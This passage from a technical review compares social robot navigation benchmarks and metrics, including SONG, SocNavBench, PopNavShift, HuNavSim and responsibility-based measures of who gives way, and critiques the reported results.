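NavThinker's results are less dramatic and easier to trust. Most of its improvement comes from looking ahead, which raised success from 43.4% to 55.9% and cut collisions from 47.3% to 39.2%. Hu and colleagues then added a penalty for approaching the humanoids' predicted paths, meant to make the robot more considerate. The penalty mainly improved success, which rose to 59.5%, while collisions barely changed and PSC fell slightly, from 90.6% to 89.9%. On Social-MP3D, NavThinker reached fewer goals than Falcon, 47.3% against 51.7%, but also had fewer collisions.

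Hu and colleagues also tested several robots in the same building, each with its own goal. NavThinker's success rate dropped to 30.0%, about half of what it achieved as the only robot, while its PSC rose to 95.6%. Here too, the personal-space score was higher when the robot completed far fewer of its tasks.

### SONG: the same task in photorealistic scenes

*SONG*, released in July 2026, makes the same task look more realistic. It builds its 1,000 scenes and 500 humanoids from small, soft-edged blobs of colour, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, which produces images close to those of a real camera. A language model gives each humanoid something to do, such as walking from reception to a desk, and other software plans the route and the body movements.

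The humanoids keep to their routes whatever the robot does, so only the robot can act to avoid a collision. They walk at 0.5 to 1.0 m/s and the robot's top speed is 0.5 m/s, so it can't outrun them. The designers place most starts and goals so that the robot is likely to meet someone, for example by sending it against a humanoid's direction of travel. The robot succeeds if it comes within 1 m of the goal in 200 steps, touches objects fewer than five times and never touches a humanoid.

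The 500 test episodes comprise 200 easy, 200 medium and 100 hard ones. The designers tested four existing navigation models without any further training, and asked five operators to steer the robot by keyboard using only its camera view and the direction to the goal. These are the results for the hard episodes:

| Controller | SR | Failed by hitting objects | Hit a humanoid | PSC | Average closest distance |
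|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | 3.0% | 96.0% | 0% | 94.4% | 1.13 m |
| NavDP | 3.0% | 63.0% | 34.0% | 96.3% | 0.46 m |
| iPlanner | 3.0% | 68.0% | 29.0% | 86.7% | 0.73 m |
| SocialNav | 0% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 85.7% | 0.73 m |
| Human operators | 80.0% | 1.5% | 18.5% | 85.2% | 0.52 m |

NoMaD beats the human operators on every measure of social behaviour in the table. It never touched a humanoid, stayed twice as far from them as the operators did, had a much better PSC and moved more smoothly. It scored well because it crashed into walls and furniture in 96% of episodes, usually, it seems, before it had come close to anyone. The operators scored worse because they drove through the crowd to the goal, which is what the task requires.

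The operators' results also give a rough idea of what is possible. Even with a person in control, the robot hit a humanoid in nearly a fifth of the hard episodes. The operators succeeded in 95.5% of the easy episodes and hit a humanoid in 2.5%, while the best model, NoMaD, succeeded in 21.5%.

The presence of people only partly explains the low scores on SONG. With all the humanoids removed, the four models still succeeded in only 23% to 41% of episodes. They have trouble finding their way through unfamiliar rooms, so the designers conclude that basic safety has to come before etiquette.

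There is weaker support for another of their conclusions, that realistic training data matters more than model size. The evidence is that NoMaD, which learned from real-world recordings, did better than larger models. But it led SocialNav by only 2.5 percentage points in the easy episodes and tied with two other models in the hard ones. NoMaD was also given a picture of the goal instead of its coordinates, so its task was slightly different.

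The designers also retrained NavDP on data from SONG and tested it on a real four-legged robot with one or two people walking towards it. Its success rate rose from 10% to 20% with one person and from 5% to 10% with two. Each condition had 20 trials, so successes rose from two to four and from one to two, too few to establish that the training helped.

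## SocNavBench and PopNavShift: how simulated pedestrians change the score

The humanoids in SONG ignore the robot, while those in Social-HM3D help avoid collisions. This difference alone can change a score greatly. When Scofano and colleagues made the humanoid in Habitat 3.0 use ORCA, their robot's collision rate fell by about a third.

Designers of simulated benchmarks have to choose between pedestrians that replay the recorded paths of real people and pedestrians programmed to react to the robot. Replayed pedestrians move realistically but cannot react to the robot, while the reactions of programmed pedestrians are only as realistic as the program. *SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses replay. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) programs eight different populations and checks whether the same robots rank in the same order with each one.

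### One crossing, two kinds of humanoid

Suppose a robot and a woman are crossing a lobby at right angles, both at 1 m/s. The robot is 4 m from where their paths cross and she is 4.4 m away, so the robot would get there 0.4 seconds before her. If neither changed speed, their centres would come within 0.4/√2 = 0.28 m of each other. Bodies of the size used in the corridor example touch when their centres are 0.55 m apart, so the two would collide.

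A real woman would probably notice the robot and hold back. If this delays her by one second, she reaches the point where their paths cross 1.4 seconds after the robot, and they pass 1.4/√2 = 0.99 m apart. A replayed humanoid keeps walking, and the robot fails the episode because of a collision that a person would have easily avoided.

If the robot instead starts 4.8 m away, the pedestrian is due to arrive 0.4 seconds before it. A considerate robot would let her go first, but this one keeps its speed. A humanoid that always gives way waits 1.8 seconds for the robot, and they again pass 0.99 m apart.

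| Due first, by 0.4 s | Replayed humanoid | Humanoid that always gives way |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | collision | passes at 0.99 m, loses 1.0 s |
| The woman | collision | passes at 0.99 m, loses 1.8 s |

The robot cuts someone off only in the second case, but it fails in both cases under replay and succeeds in both with the obliging humanoid. The time the humanoid lost is the only measure that distinguishes the two cases.

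Replay would, however, reveal the corridor robot's problem from the start. In a recording made without a robot, the woman would walk straight on, and the robot would drive into her instead of earning a perfect score.

Simulated pedestrians that give way hide this kind of behaviour in practice too. In *Crowd against the machine*, Grzeskowiak, Gonon and colleagues (2021) sent a simulated robot straight down a corridor with no regard for the crowd. At the lowest density, one humanoid per 10 m², it tied for the best collision score with two methods that try to avoid people, because the crowd steered around it. Its lack of avoidance affected the score only when the corridor was fuller. In *Characterizing the Complexity of Social Robot Navigation Scenarios*, Stratton, Hauser and Mavrogiannis (2024) call the humanoids in many simulated tests "overly submissive" and note that a "blind" robot driving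 straight ahead can outperform state-of-the-art methods in such tests.

### SocNavBench: real paths without reactions

SocNavBench takes its paths from ETH and UCY, two widely used collections of pedestrian recordings. Biswas and colleagues picked 33 episodes by hand and left out nearly empty scenes. Each episode lasts up to 60 seconds and has between 24 and 72 humanoids, 44 on average. Some walk in groups, some overtake, and some stand waiting. Where possible, the robot starts and ends at places that make sense in the setting, such as the exit of a building and the end of a pavement.

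The case for replay rests on the assumption that the people in the recordings were walking where they wanted to, since they had no robot around them. A robot that hits or crowds a humanoid on one of these paths would have forced the real person to change course.

The measures fall into four groups:

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Path quality | path length, length compared with a straight line, travel time, how far the robot's heading strays from the direction of the goal, and the share of the distance left in unfinished episodes |
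| Motion quality | average speed, energy use, acceleration and jerk |
| Pedestrian disruption | distance to the nearest humanoid and time to collision |
| General statistics | success rate, causes of failure, total collisions and planning time |

Biswas and colleagues recommend reading the two disruption measures together. A robot travelling just behind a group is close to it, but its time to collision is long because everyone is moving the same way. A robot that cuts across the group is also close, but its time to collision is short, which suggests that it is in the way.

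Each of the four robots tested received everyone's exact position. SA-CADRL is a policy trained by reinforcement learning with some social rules built in. The last robot in the table plans a route around walls but ignores people. The averages for path, time and jerk cover the 29 episodes that all four robots completed.

| Robot | Successes out of 33 | Failures from hitting a humanoid | Path | Time | Jerk (m/s³) |
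|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force model | 32 | 0 | 17.3 m | 15.9 s | 2.7 |
| ORCA | 24 | 8 | 17.7 m | 22.1 s | 6.3 |
| SA-CADRL | 18 | 14 | 15.7 m | 15.1 s | 31.7 |
| Ignores people | 9 | 23 | 15.9 m | 16.1 s | 180.9 |

The robot that ignores people reached its goal in all but one of the 33 episodes, but it hit at least one humanoid in 23 of them. Its disregard for people therefore shows up in replay, though it did not with the sparse reactive crowd. The social force robot did best because it took wide detours around groups at close to full speed. The order of the middle two robots is less certain because, with only 33 episodes, their success rates each have a standard error of eight or nine percentage points.

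Replay also puts some methods at a disadvantage. ORCA splits the correction needed to avoid a collision between two agents, but replayed pedestrians never make their half, so Biswas and colleagues assigned the whole correction to the robot. They ran SA-CADRL without retraining it, although its developers had trained it among agents that all followed the same policy. They attribute its collisions to crowded situations that were absent from its training, but another part of the cause may be that the replayed pedestrians did not make room for the robot.

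According to the SocNavBench paper, replaying recorded pedestrians who don't react to the robot suits a wide pavement with a dense flow of people, or a hospital where a laundry robot should never hold up a nurse. But it doesn't suit a supermarket aisle, where someone walking down the middle would normally move over for anyone coming the other way. The benchmark still uses replay because every model of reactive pedestrians builds in assumptions about how fast people walk and how close they will let others come.

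### Programmed reactions: SEAN 2.0 and HuNavSim

*SEAN 2.0* (Tsoi, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) uses the social force model to move humanoids that react to the robot, and randomly varies the distance each one keeps from it. The simulator also labels the robot's situation at each moment as crossing someone's path, moving along a path with others, joining a group, leaving a group, or having nobody nearby.

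Even where the humanoids walk affects the results. In one set-up, 62 humanoids walked between random points. In another, the same number moved around a network of waypoints and places to stop and talk. Across the same four navigation policies, the robot came within 0.45 m of a humanoid an average of 1.9 times per episode in the first set-up and 2.5 times in the second.

Pérez-Higueras, Otero and colleagues (2023), in *HuNavSim*, give each humanoid one of six reactions to the robot:

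- **Regular:** treats it as another pedestrian.
- **Impassive:** treats it as an obstacle.
- **Surprised:** stops and looks at it.
- **Curious:** approaches it slowly, then loses interest after about 30 seconds.
- **Scared:** stays well away and walks more slowly.
- **Threatening:** keeps stepping in front of it for about 40 seconds.

In a small test with three planners, the best planner depended on which type of humanoid the robot met. A planner that predicts people's movements with the social force model spent the least time in the regular humanoid's personal space, 1.5% compared with 4.3% and 4.8% for the other two. It spent the most time in the curious humanoid's personal space, 13.9% compared with 10.0% and 11.9%. All three planners spent between 45% and 58% of the time within the threatening humanoid's intimate distance, largely because of that humanoid's behavior.

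*HuNavSim 2.0* (Escudero-Jiménez, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of HuNavSim, which adds random variation to the social force settings and supports longer scripts. In one script, a warehouse worker inspects the robot, returns to work and later starts a conversation with a colleague. *Demonstrating Arena 5.0* (Shcherbyna, Kästner and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that uses HuNavSim for its pedestrians.

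Real people may not fit the "regular" type very well. *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz, 2024) compared a social force model with recordings of pedestrians near a robot. When the model treated the robot as another pedestrian, its predictions of where people would walk were off by 0.75 m on average. Adding a separate force for the robot reduced the error to 0.59 m, which is still more than the 0.45 m at which many benchmarks begin to count intrusions.

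Agrawal and colleagues also ran each simulated scene twice, first with the robot's force on and then with it off, to see how far the robot pushed the humanoids off course. PopNavShift uses a similar comparison to measure how much time they lose.

### PopNavShift: the same encounter with a different population

Tan and colleagues built 312 episodes from five kinds of encounter: a two-way pavement, a head-on meeting, a crossing, a bottleneck and a partly blocked path. The spaces are 1.8 to 4.2 m wide, with three levels of crowding and two robot speeds. The episodes cover 104 physical settings, each in three versions with different starting positions and walking directions. They ran each episode with every pairing of eight populations and three robot controllers, for 7,488 runs in all. Across populations, an episode keeps the same layout, starting positions and controllers, while the humanoids'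 behaviour changes.

The simulated pedestrians' behaviour comes from 600 synthetic personas, which are short descriptions of invented people covering factors such as patience, mobility, trust in technology and time pressure. For each persona, a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answers eight questions about meeting a robot, with choices such as slowing down, yielding or taking a detour. It also rates preferences such as clearance and willingness to wait on five-level scales.

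Fixed formulas turn the answers into seven settings: walking speed, clearance from the robot, strength of avoidance, readiness to yield, reaction delay, the distance at which a detour begins, and willingness to use small gaps. For example, clearance ranges from 0.30 to 1.20 m. The fourth of the five levels is three-quarters of the way up that range, so that humanoid tries to stay 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.98 m from the robot.

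| Population | Who is in it | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | identical humanoids with median settings | 1 |
| Mixed | everyone | 600 |
| High time pressure | people facing a deadline or emergency | 49 |
| Mobility support | people with a stated mobility need | 45 |
| High caution | the upper quartile on clearance, yielding and gaps | 170 |
| Low robot trust | people with low or very low trust in the robot | 197 |
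| Matched base | people with no rush or moderate time pressure | 202 |
| Matched deadline | the same 202 people, now with a deadline | 202 |

The last two populations give the cleanest comparison because they have the same personas in the same places, and the persona descriptions differ only in the deadline.

The three controllers differ in how much of the avoiding the robot does. The reactive controller looks two seconds ahead and changes course only when a conflict is close. The early-yielding controller looks 4.5 seconds ahead, pulls aside and waits. Robot-ORCA leaves part of the avoiding to the humanoid.

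### Time lost because of the robot

To measure the burden on pedestrians, Tan and colleagues run every episode again without the robot. A humanoid's added delay is then:

ΔT = travel time with the robot − travel time without it

In the lobby, ΔT would be 1.0 seconds in the first case and 1.8 in the second. For each physical setting, Tan and colleagues report the mean delay and the "worst-decile" delay, which is the average of the longest tenth of delays (the two longest, if there are 20 humanoids). A humanoid must finish both runs to have a ΔT, so the measure leaves out any that the robot blocked completely.

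| Outcome | Reactive | Early yielding | Robot-ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Collision with a humanoid | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Collision with surroundings | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Robot travel time | 22.9 s | 28.4 s | 24.2 s |
| Mean added delay | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Worst-decile delay | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

The reactive robot would rank first on success rate or travel time, although it delays people the most. The early-yielding robot is supposed to put pedestrians first, yet it hits them most often and delays them more than Robot-ORCA does. Robot-ORCA has the lowest delays, but the humanoids in this test also use ORCA, so they move as it assumes they will, and real people might be less accommodating.

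### How often the ranking changes

Tan and colleagues compare two controllers at a time in the same physical setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reactive robot delays unhurried humanoids by 1.4 seconds and the early-yielding robot delays them by 1.1. When the humanoids have a deadline, the reactive robot delays them by 1.0 seconds and the early-yielding robot by 1.3. This counts as a reversal because the early-yielding robot went from better to worse. The table gives the share of comparisons that reversed, excluding ties.

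| Ranking based on | Deadline added to the same personas | All 28 pairs of populations | All pairs, only settings every robot completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot travel time | 8.6% | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Mean added delay | 22.4% | 25.8% | 21.5% |
| Worst-decile delay | 23.9% | 24.8% | 22.1% |

Changing the pedestrian population reverses about one in four comparisons by pedestrian delay, whereas about half would reverse if the order were random each time. Rankings by robot travel time are much more stable. The deadline also reduced delays with the reactive robot and Robot-ORCA but increased them with early yielding.

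Some of these reversals probably matter little. A reversal counts if the difference exceeds 0.02 seconds, but no pedestrian would notice a few hundredths of a second. The averages can also be based on very few humanoids. A head-on setting has one humanoid in each of three versions, so its mean delay comes from at most three values.

As a check, Tan and colleagues shuffled the motion settings among the personas and rebuilt five of the populations, which should leave those populations differing largely by chance. Mean-delay rankings still reversed in 19.8% of comparisons, down from 28.4% before the shuffle. Much of the instability may therefore come from which individuals are in an episode, and only part of it from real differences between populations, such as cautious and hurried ones. The deadline comparison largely avoids this problem because it keeps the same personas in the same places.

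The size of the effect also depends on the simulator. Tan and colleagues repeated a smaller set of obstacle-free episodes with a second movement model, in which humanoids respond to visual signs of a coming collision. Rankings by mean pedestrian delay reversed in 35.2% of comparisons, against 10.5% with ORCA humanoids in the same settings. Rankings by robot travel time reversed in 2.4% and 3.2%, respectively. A simpler way of turning answers into motion settings also raised the reversal rate for mean delay, from 24.5% to 37.5%. No single percentage deserves much weight, but in every version that Tan and colleagues report for both measures, rankings by pedestrian delay changed more often than rankings by robot travel time.

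The choice of simulated population also affected delay more in narrow spaces. The gap in mean delay between the best and worst populations for a given controller was 2.23 seconds in spaces 1.8 m wide and 0.50 seconds in spaces 4.2 m wide. Part of this difference comes from robots failing in the narrow spaces, because the gap no longer shrinks steadily with width when the comparison includes only settings that every robot completed.

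Stratton and colleagues varied one feature of a simulated scene at a time, with 500 scenarios per condition, and found that crowding and narrow spaces hurt performance most. Mixing cooperative humanoids with inattentive ones had a weaker effect. This result may be compatible with PopNavShift, because they measured the robot's success, travel time, turning and distance from others, but not the time pedestrians lost. PopNavShift also finds that the robot's travel time is the less sensitive of the two time measures.

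Tan and colleagues describe their populations as controlled inputs to a simulation, not estimates of how any city, culture or group behaves. They did not check the personas' answers against the movements of real people, and the deadline result is not evidence of how deadlines affect real pedestrians. Their humanoids are discs that don't walk in groups, and a simulated wheelchair user takes up no more room than anyone else. The robot also has perfect information about its immediate surroundings.

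### What a ranking from one pedestrian model supports

A good result under replay is evidence that a robot keeps clear of the paths people take when no robot is there. This is useful when assessing a hospital robot that must never hold up staff. The result doesn't show how well the robot would share a narrow aisle with someone willing to move over, or how often it would hit real people.

If robot A is faster than robot B in tests with one reactive pedestrian model, it will probably also be faster with other programmed populations, since more than 90% of such comparisons held in PopNavShift's main test. If A delays people less, that result needs to be checked with several populations, and preferably with more than one movement model. Neither result shows how real pedestrians would respond or whether they would mind the delay.

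Testing the same robots under both replay and reactive simulation would make each result more informative. A robot that succeeds under replay can do all the avoiding itself. If it also gets through a reactive crowd without adding much delay, it is less likely to be relying on people to make room.

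## Conflict intensity and responsibility: measuring who gave way

As the corridor example showed, distance and collision measures don't show who made room. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, demonstrated this with two simulated agents, a "robot" and a "human", walking towards each other from 20 m apart. Each agent either used the social force model to avoid the other or walked straight ahead.

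When only one of them swerved, the closest distance was 1.18 m and the lowest time to collision was 3.63 seconds, regardless of which one swerved. The uncooperative robot again scored better on jerk. Wenzel and Probst therefore proposed two new measures. Conflict intensity measures how serious an encounter was, and responsibility measures who resolved it.

### How the measures work

Two agents are in conflict if they would collide by keeping their current velocities. The calculation starts with D, the predicted distance between their centres at the closest point:

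D = |r × v| / |v|

Here r is the position of one agent relative to the other, v is their relative velocity, and × is the cross product. If s₁ and s₂ are the radii of the two bodies, the conflict potential is:

CP = max(0, 1 − D / (s₁ + s₂))

CP is 1 when the agents are heading straight for each other and 0 when they would just miss. Conflict intensity adds it up over the encounter:

I = ∫ CP dt

To find an agent's responsibility, the software asks at every time step what CP would have been if that agent had kept its previous velocity while the other moved as it did. The difference is the agent's contribution. With CP₀ for the conflict potential at the start, responsibility is the sum over all steps:

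R = (1 / CP₀) · Σ (CP without the agent's change − actual CP)

Wenzel and Probst print the subtraction in the reverse order, which would make R negative for an agent that helps. Their follow-up paper, *Responsibility and Engagement*, corrects the sign.

### A head-on encounter in three versions

In the corridor encounter, suppose the two bodies touch at 0.55 m. Whoever yields turns a little more every half second, and each turn adds a quarter of the 0.55 m, about 0.14 m, to D. CP falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If both yield, CP falls twice as fast. In every version, whoever yields keeps turning until the two are due to pass at 0.8 m.

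| Who yields | CP every half second | Intensity | Robot's R | Woman's R | Minimum distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 m | no |
| Woman | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 m | no |
| Both | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 m | no |

Minimum distance and collisions are the same in every case. Intensity is lower when the robot and the woman both give way, but only responsibility distinguishes a robot that gave way from one that left the woman to do so.

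The shares are reliable only if the time steps are short. If both agents turned sharply within a single step, and either turn alone would have been enough to avoid the conflict, removing either one would leave CP at 0, so neither agent would get any credit.

### The simulated tests

Wenzel and Probst got the same pattern in their own test:

| Who swerves | Intensity | Robot's R | Other agent's R |
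|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Other agent | 4.91 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot | 4.91 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 3.89 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This is an easy test, since either one agent does all or none of the giving way, or the two behave identically. The intensity values also depend on when the recording starts, because two people walking towards each other from 100 m apart already have a CP of 1.

The follow-up deals with this by multiplying CP by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the 12 seconds before the closest encounter. It also attributes any conflict that neither agent resolved to "time". Finally, it adds a measure called engagement, the share of the conflict that an agent created by changing its movement.

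Measuring engagement is useful when a robot avoids one person by turning towards another. In one test, a robot met two humanoids walking together. When it drove between them, it did 41% of the avoiding with the first and 25% with the second, and it caused 56% of the conflict with the second by swerving away from the first. When it went round both on the first humanoid's side, it did 57% of the avoiding with the first and had no conflict with the second.

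The measures also distinguished between three robots crossing a 10 m square with 20 humanoids. A robot that drove straight ahead had a responsibility of zero. One using the dynamic window approach, with sensors limited to 1 m, had a median of about 3%, and one using the social force model had a median of about 33%. Foresight evidently raised the score. However, the humanoids also used the social force model, so the third robot was behaving as they did.

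The time weighting makes an early reaction count for less than a late one, an awkward side effect that the follow-up acknowledges. Suppose the robot removes half of the conflict potential nine seconds before the closest encounter, when the weight is 0.25, and the woman removes the other half three seconds before, when it is 0.75. The robot gets 25% of the responsibility and the woman gets 75%, although a robot that moves early is probably easier to deal with. The follow-up suggests ending the weighting when the conflict ends instead.

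### Earlier measures of interference

Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms*, had already proposed three ways to capture how far a robot interferes with people:

- **Personal space:** the reverse of PSC, with 1.2 m as the suggested threshold.
- **Projected path:** how much of the episode a rectangle projected ahead of the robot overlaps one projected ahead of a person. The rectangles get longer with speed.
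- **Aggregated time:** the total time that the robot and all the pedestrians take to reach their goals.

The projected-path measure can register a problem while the robot is still several metres away. But it is symmetrical, like distance, because the rectangles overlap in the same way whoever is at fault. Aggregated time is also symmetrical, because a two-second wait adds two seconds to the total whether the robot or the woman waits. It can reward inconsiderate behaviour, since a robot that saves itself five seconds by delaying two people for two seconds each lowers the total by one second. The added delay in PopNavShift avoids this by counting only the pedestrians' time.

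In tests of four learned policies, RGL had the lowest aggregated time, 138 seconds, but its robot also moved fastest and spent the most time in people's personal space. GA3C-CADRL did best on personal space and projected path, but its aggregated time was 152 seconds. Wang and colleagues call that the worst time of the four, though their table gives CADRL 154 seconds. The results suggest that keeping away from people and saving everyone time are different goals.

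### Counting the moves a person has left

Another approach is to ask how much freedom a robot leaves the people around it. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a quantity called human empowerment, which is high when a person's choice of action makes a real difference to what happens next:

E = max [H(u | z) − H(u | z, z′)]

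H measures uncertainty, z is the person's current situation, u is the action and z′ is the situation that follows. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose actions. If the woman can step in any of four directions, each with a different result, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Blocking two of those steps reduces it to 1 bit.

Van der Heiden and colleagues trained a robot with a reward that gave 75% of the weight to the estimated empowerment of nearby humanoids and 25% to reaching its goal safely. The robot took 10.9 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 10.6 for SARL, a policy trained without empowerment. But the humanoids' average travel time fell from 10.7 seconds to 9.1, the same as when they couldn't see the robot and so had no reason to avoid it. The average distance between robot and humanoid was almost the same for both policies, at 0.43 m and 0.41 m, so it would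 not have shown the improvement.

Thirty people also steered a humanoid across the robot's path in a simulator and rated the robot's social behaviour, and the empowerment robot scored highest. These are good results for a training method, but van der Heiden and colleagues did not use empowerment to score other robots. Their version also leaves out stationary objects, so it would not account for the wall behind the woman.

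George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, count the available moves more directly. They work out which accelerations a person could choose without a collision, first with the robot's actual movement and then with the movement normally expected of it. The score is the share of options that the robot took away:

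FeAR = (V expected − V actual) / V expected

V is the size of an agent's set of safe accelerations. In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian slows down. The robot scores 0.3 because it reduced the pedestrian's V by 30%, and the pedestrian scores −0.1 for increasing the robot's V by 10%.

This measure can miss harm that two agents cause together. If both accelerate towards someone standing between them, each scores zero because the other alone would have caused a collision. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the measure to groups for this reason.

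### Responsibility with real people

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) measured responsibility in a hallway 2 m wide. Forty-five participants walked back and forth past a robot that used five controllers in turn. The controllers differed in what the robot's motion was meant to signal. The table's second column shows how long before the closest encounter the predicted gap reached a comfortable 0.8 m and stayed there.

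| What the motion signals | Conflict settled | Robot's share of avoiding | Competence rating (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passing side that is already emerging | 1.63 s before | 23% | 5.75 |
| The side the participant seems less likely to take | 1.16 s before | 19% | 5.66 |
| A side picked at random | 1.22 s before | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s before | 14% | 5.05 |
| The robot's destination | 0.08 s before | 9% | 4.62 |

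Even with the best controller, participants did more than three-quarters of the avoiding. The robot's low speed may be part of the reason. It drove at about 0.33 m/s while participants walked at 1.11 m/s, and in the simulated overtaking test the faster agent had more of the responsibility.

Participants generally rated the robots that did more of the avoiding as more competent, which is some evidence that the measure captures something people care about. However, they gave equal ratings to the robot that picked a side at random and the one that signalled nothing, even though the first did more of the avoiding. Goyal and colleagues also added this analysis after seeing the main results. In a second experiment, another 45 participants answered questions about an audio recording as they walked. The robot's share of the avoiding was still higher with the two adaptive controllers than with no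 signalling, but the ratings no longer differed reliably.

People seem much less accommodating in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026). Eighty participants, two at a time, built towers of blocks in a 3.5 m by 3.5 m space while a robot drove between the tables. In Toulouse, average responsibility was 0.18 for the robot and 0.02 for the participants. In Michigan, it was 0.03 for the robot and −0.04 for the participants. The negative value means that the Michigan participants tended to move onto a more direct collision course.

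These figures are averages over time rather than each party's share of the avoidance, so they can't be compared directly with the hallway figures. Participants in Michigan often reached around the small robot to get to their blocks, so some of their apparent lack of cooperation may simply reflect where they needed to go.

### When the person should give way

A robot with a responsibility of zero isn't always at fault. If a fast walker comes up behind a delivery robot, nobody expects the robot to move aside. But if the robot comes up behind a slow walker who has to leap out of its way, a score of zero is unacceptable. A hospital robot carrying an emergency drug might also be right to let others make room.

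*Responsibility and Engagement* responds that the measure describes who resolved a conflict, not who should have, so it is best for comparing different robot movements in the same situation. The follow-up proposes measuring responsibility in recordings of people walking among each other, then asking people what share they expect of a robot. Until someone does this, there is no basis for treating 50% or any other share as the right target.

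Vaglio and colleagues handle fault more simply when they train their robot. A collision incurs the largest penalty if the pedestrian was visible ahead and the robot kept going when it should have stopped. Other collisions with pedestrians incur smaller penalties because the robot was not solely responsible.

George and colleagues include the expected behaviour in the formula, but the score depends on whose expectations they use. In one of their examples, an agent swerves right to let another pass. The swerve is courteous if the norm is to walk straight on, but counts as obstruction if the norm is to yield to the left.

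### Robots that yield too much

A robot can also be too willing to yield. *Beyond Omakase* (2025) describes the "freezing robot problem", in which a cautious planner leaves so much room around each pedestrian that no path remains. The pavement robot in *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) kept stopping in a narrow passage until someone intervened, and got stuck at a crossing because a pedestrian stayed nearby.

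A robot that stops can confuse people as well as delay them. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed cleaning robots in a busy airport and describe how a sudden halt can make people stop too, unsure whether to go or wait. But *Look Further* (2026) cites an earlier study in which participants found stopping the most polite behaviour and trusted it most. The robot in *Look Further* starts making room from 8 m away, which gives people more time to see what it is doing.

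Responsibility handles some of these cases well. If a robot stops in the middle of the corridor, the woman is still walking straight at it, so CP stays at 1 and the robot gets no credit. This is an advantage over the backup-yield rate in Habitat 3.0, which could count such a stop as yielding.

At a crossing, however, a robot that stops short of the woman's path gets full credit, even if it is now blocking a doorway someone else needs. If the robot and the woman both stop and wait for each other, their relative velocity is zero, so the formula for D divides by zero and the measure is undefined for standoffs, which are the most important case to detect.

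*Responsibility and Engagement* reports a related failure in which two simulated agents walked side by side, each blocking the other's way and gradually slowing down. Both earned substantial credit although the conflict barely changed. According to the paper, this should be rarer in reality because it depends on perfect symmetry. It is still safest to read a high responsibility score alongside the robot's travel time and the delay to everyone nearby.

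### What the person would have done anyway

The responsibility formula also assumes that each agent would have kept the same speed and direction if the other hadn't been there. If the woman turns towards an office she was always going to enter, and this takes her out of the robot's path, she gets credit for avoiding the robot. If the turn takes her into the robot's path instead, the original version of the formula gives her a negative score.

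According to the follow-up paper, the measure works best in open spaces, where people can walk in straight lines. If researchers had full knowledge of a person's goal and surroundings, they could replace the straight line with the best route to that goal, but they rarely have this information. The paper suggests allowing for curved paths instead.

*SACSoN* (2023) uses the same kind of comparison to train a robot, between how a person acts near the robot and how they would have acted without it. Recordings of a robot among people indoors help estimate the difference. Researchers can rerun a simulated episode without the robot, as in PopNavShift, but they can't repeat a real encounter exactly because a person's walking varies each time.

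## ABotN-PointBench and SocialNav-SUB: social rules beyond distance

Responsibility can only be measured when two parties are heading for a collision. But a robot can behave badly with nobody in its way, for example by driving down a vehicle lane, crossing a lawn that people walk around, or passing between two people who are talking. Suppose two people are talking in a lobby, 2.6 m apart, and the robot drives midway between them. It stays at least 1.3 m from each of them, so its PSC is perfect even with Hall's 1.2 m as the threshold. Conflict intensity is zero because the robot was never going to hit anyone.

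ABotN-PointBench uses maps of where a robot may and may not drive. SocialNav-SUB tests whether vision-language models can tell what is happening in a scene with people. Neither benchmark tests for interrupting a conversation.

### A map of permitted ground

Gong, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced ABotN-PointBench in *ABot-N1*, a paper named after the navigation model it also presents. They scanned 31 real places, including shopping malls, parks and road junctions, and rebuilt them with 3D Gaussian splatting, the technique used in SONG. Annotators then marked the ground in each scene as permitted or forbidden. Pavements, pedestrian crossings and building entrances are permitted, while vehicle lanes, cycle lanes, lawns, flower beds and obstacles such as pillars and parked bicycles are forbidden.

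The robot receives camera images and the coordinates of its goal, but not the map. The 225 outdoor routes are 5 to 50 m long, and the 240 indoor routes are 3 to 20 m long.

The map also improves SPL, because A\* uses it to find the shortest permitted route. Suppose the goal is at the opposite corner of an 18 by 24 m lawn. The straight line across the grass is 30 m, and the pavement around two sides is 42 m. If SPL used the straight line, a robot that kept to the pavement would score 30/42 = 0.71. With the permitted route as the reference, it scores 1.0, and a robot that cuts across the grass scores no higher.

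A fixed map can't represent rules that change over time. It marks a pedestrian crossing as permitted whether the light is red or green. In a demonstration on a real four-legged robot, ABot-N1 waited for the green light, but the benchmark would give the same score to a robot that crossed on red. Gong and colleagues also don't mention any pedestrians in the benchmark, so it tests rules about places rather than behaviour towards people.

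### How a violation enters the score

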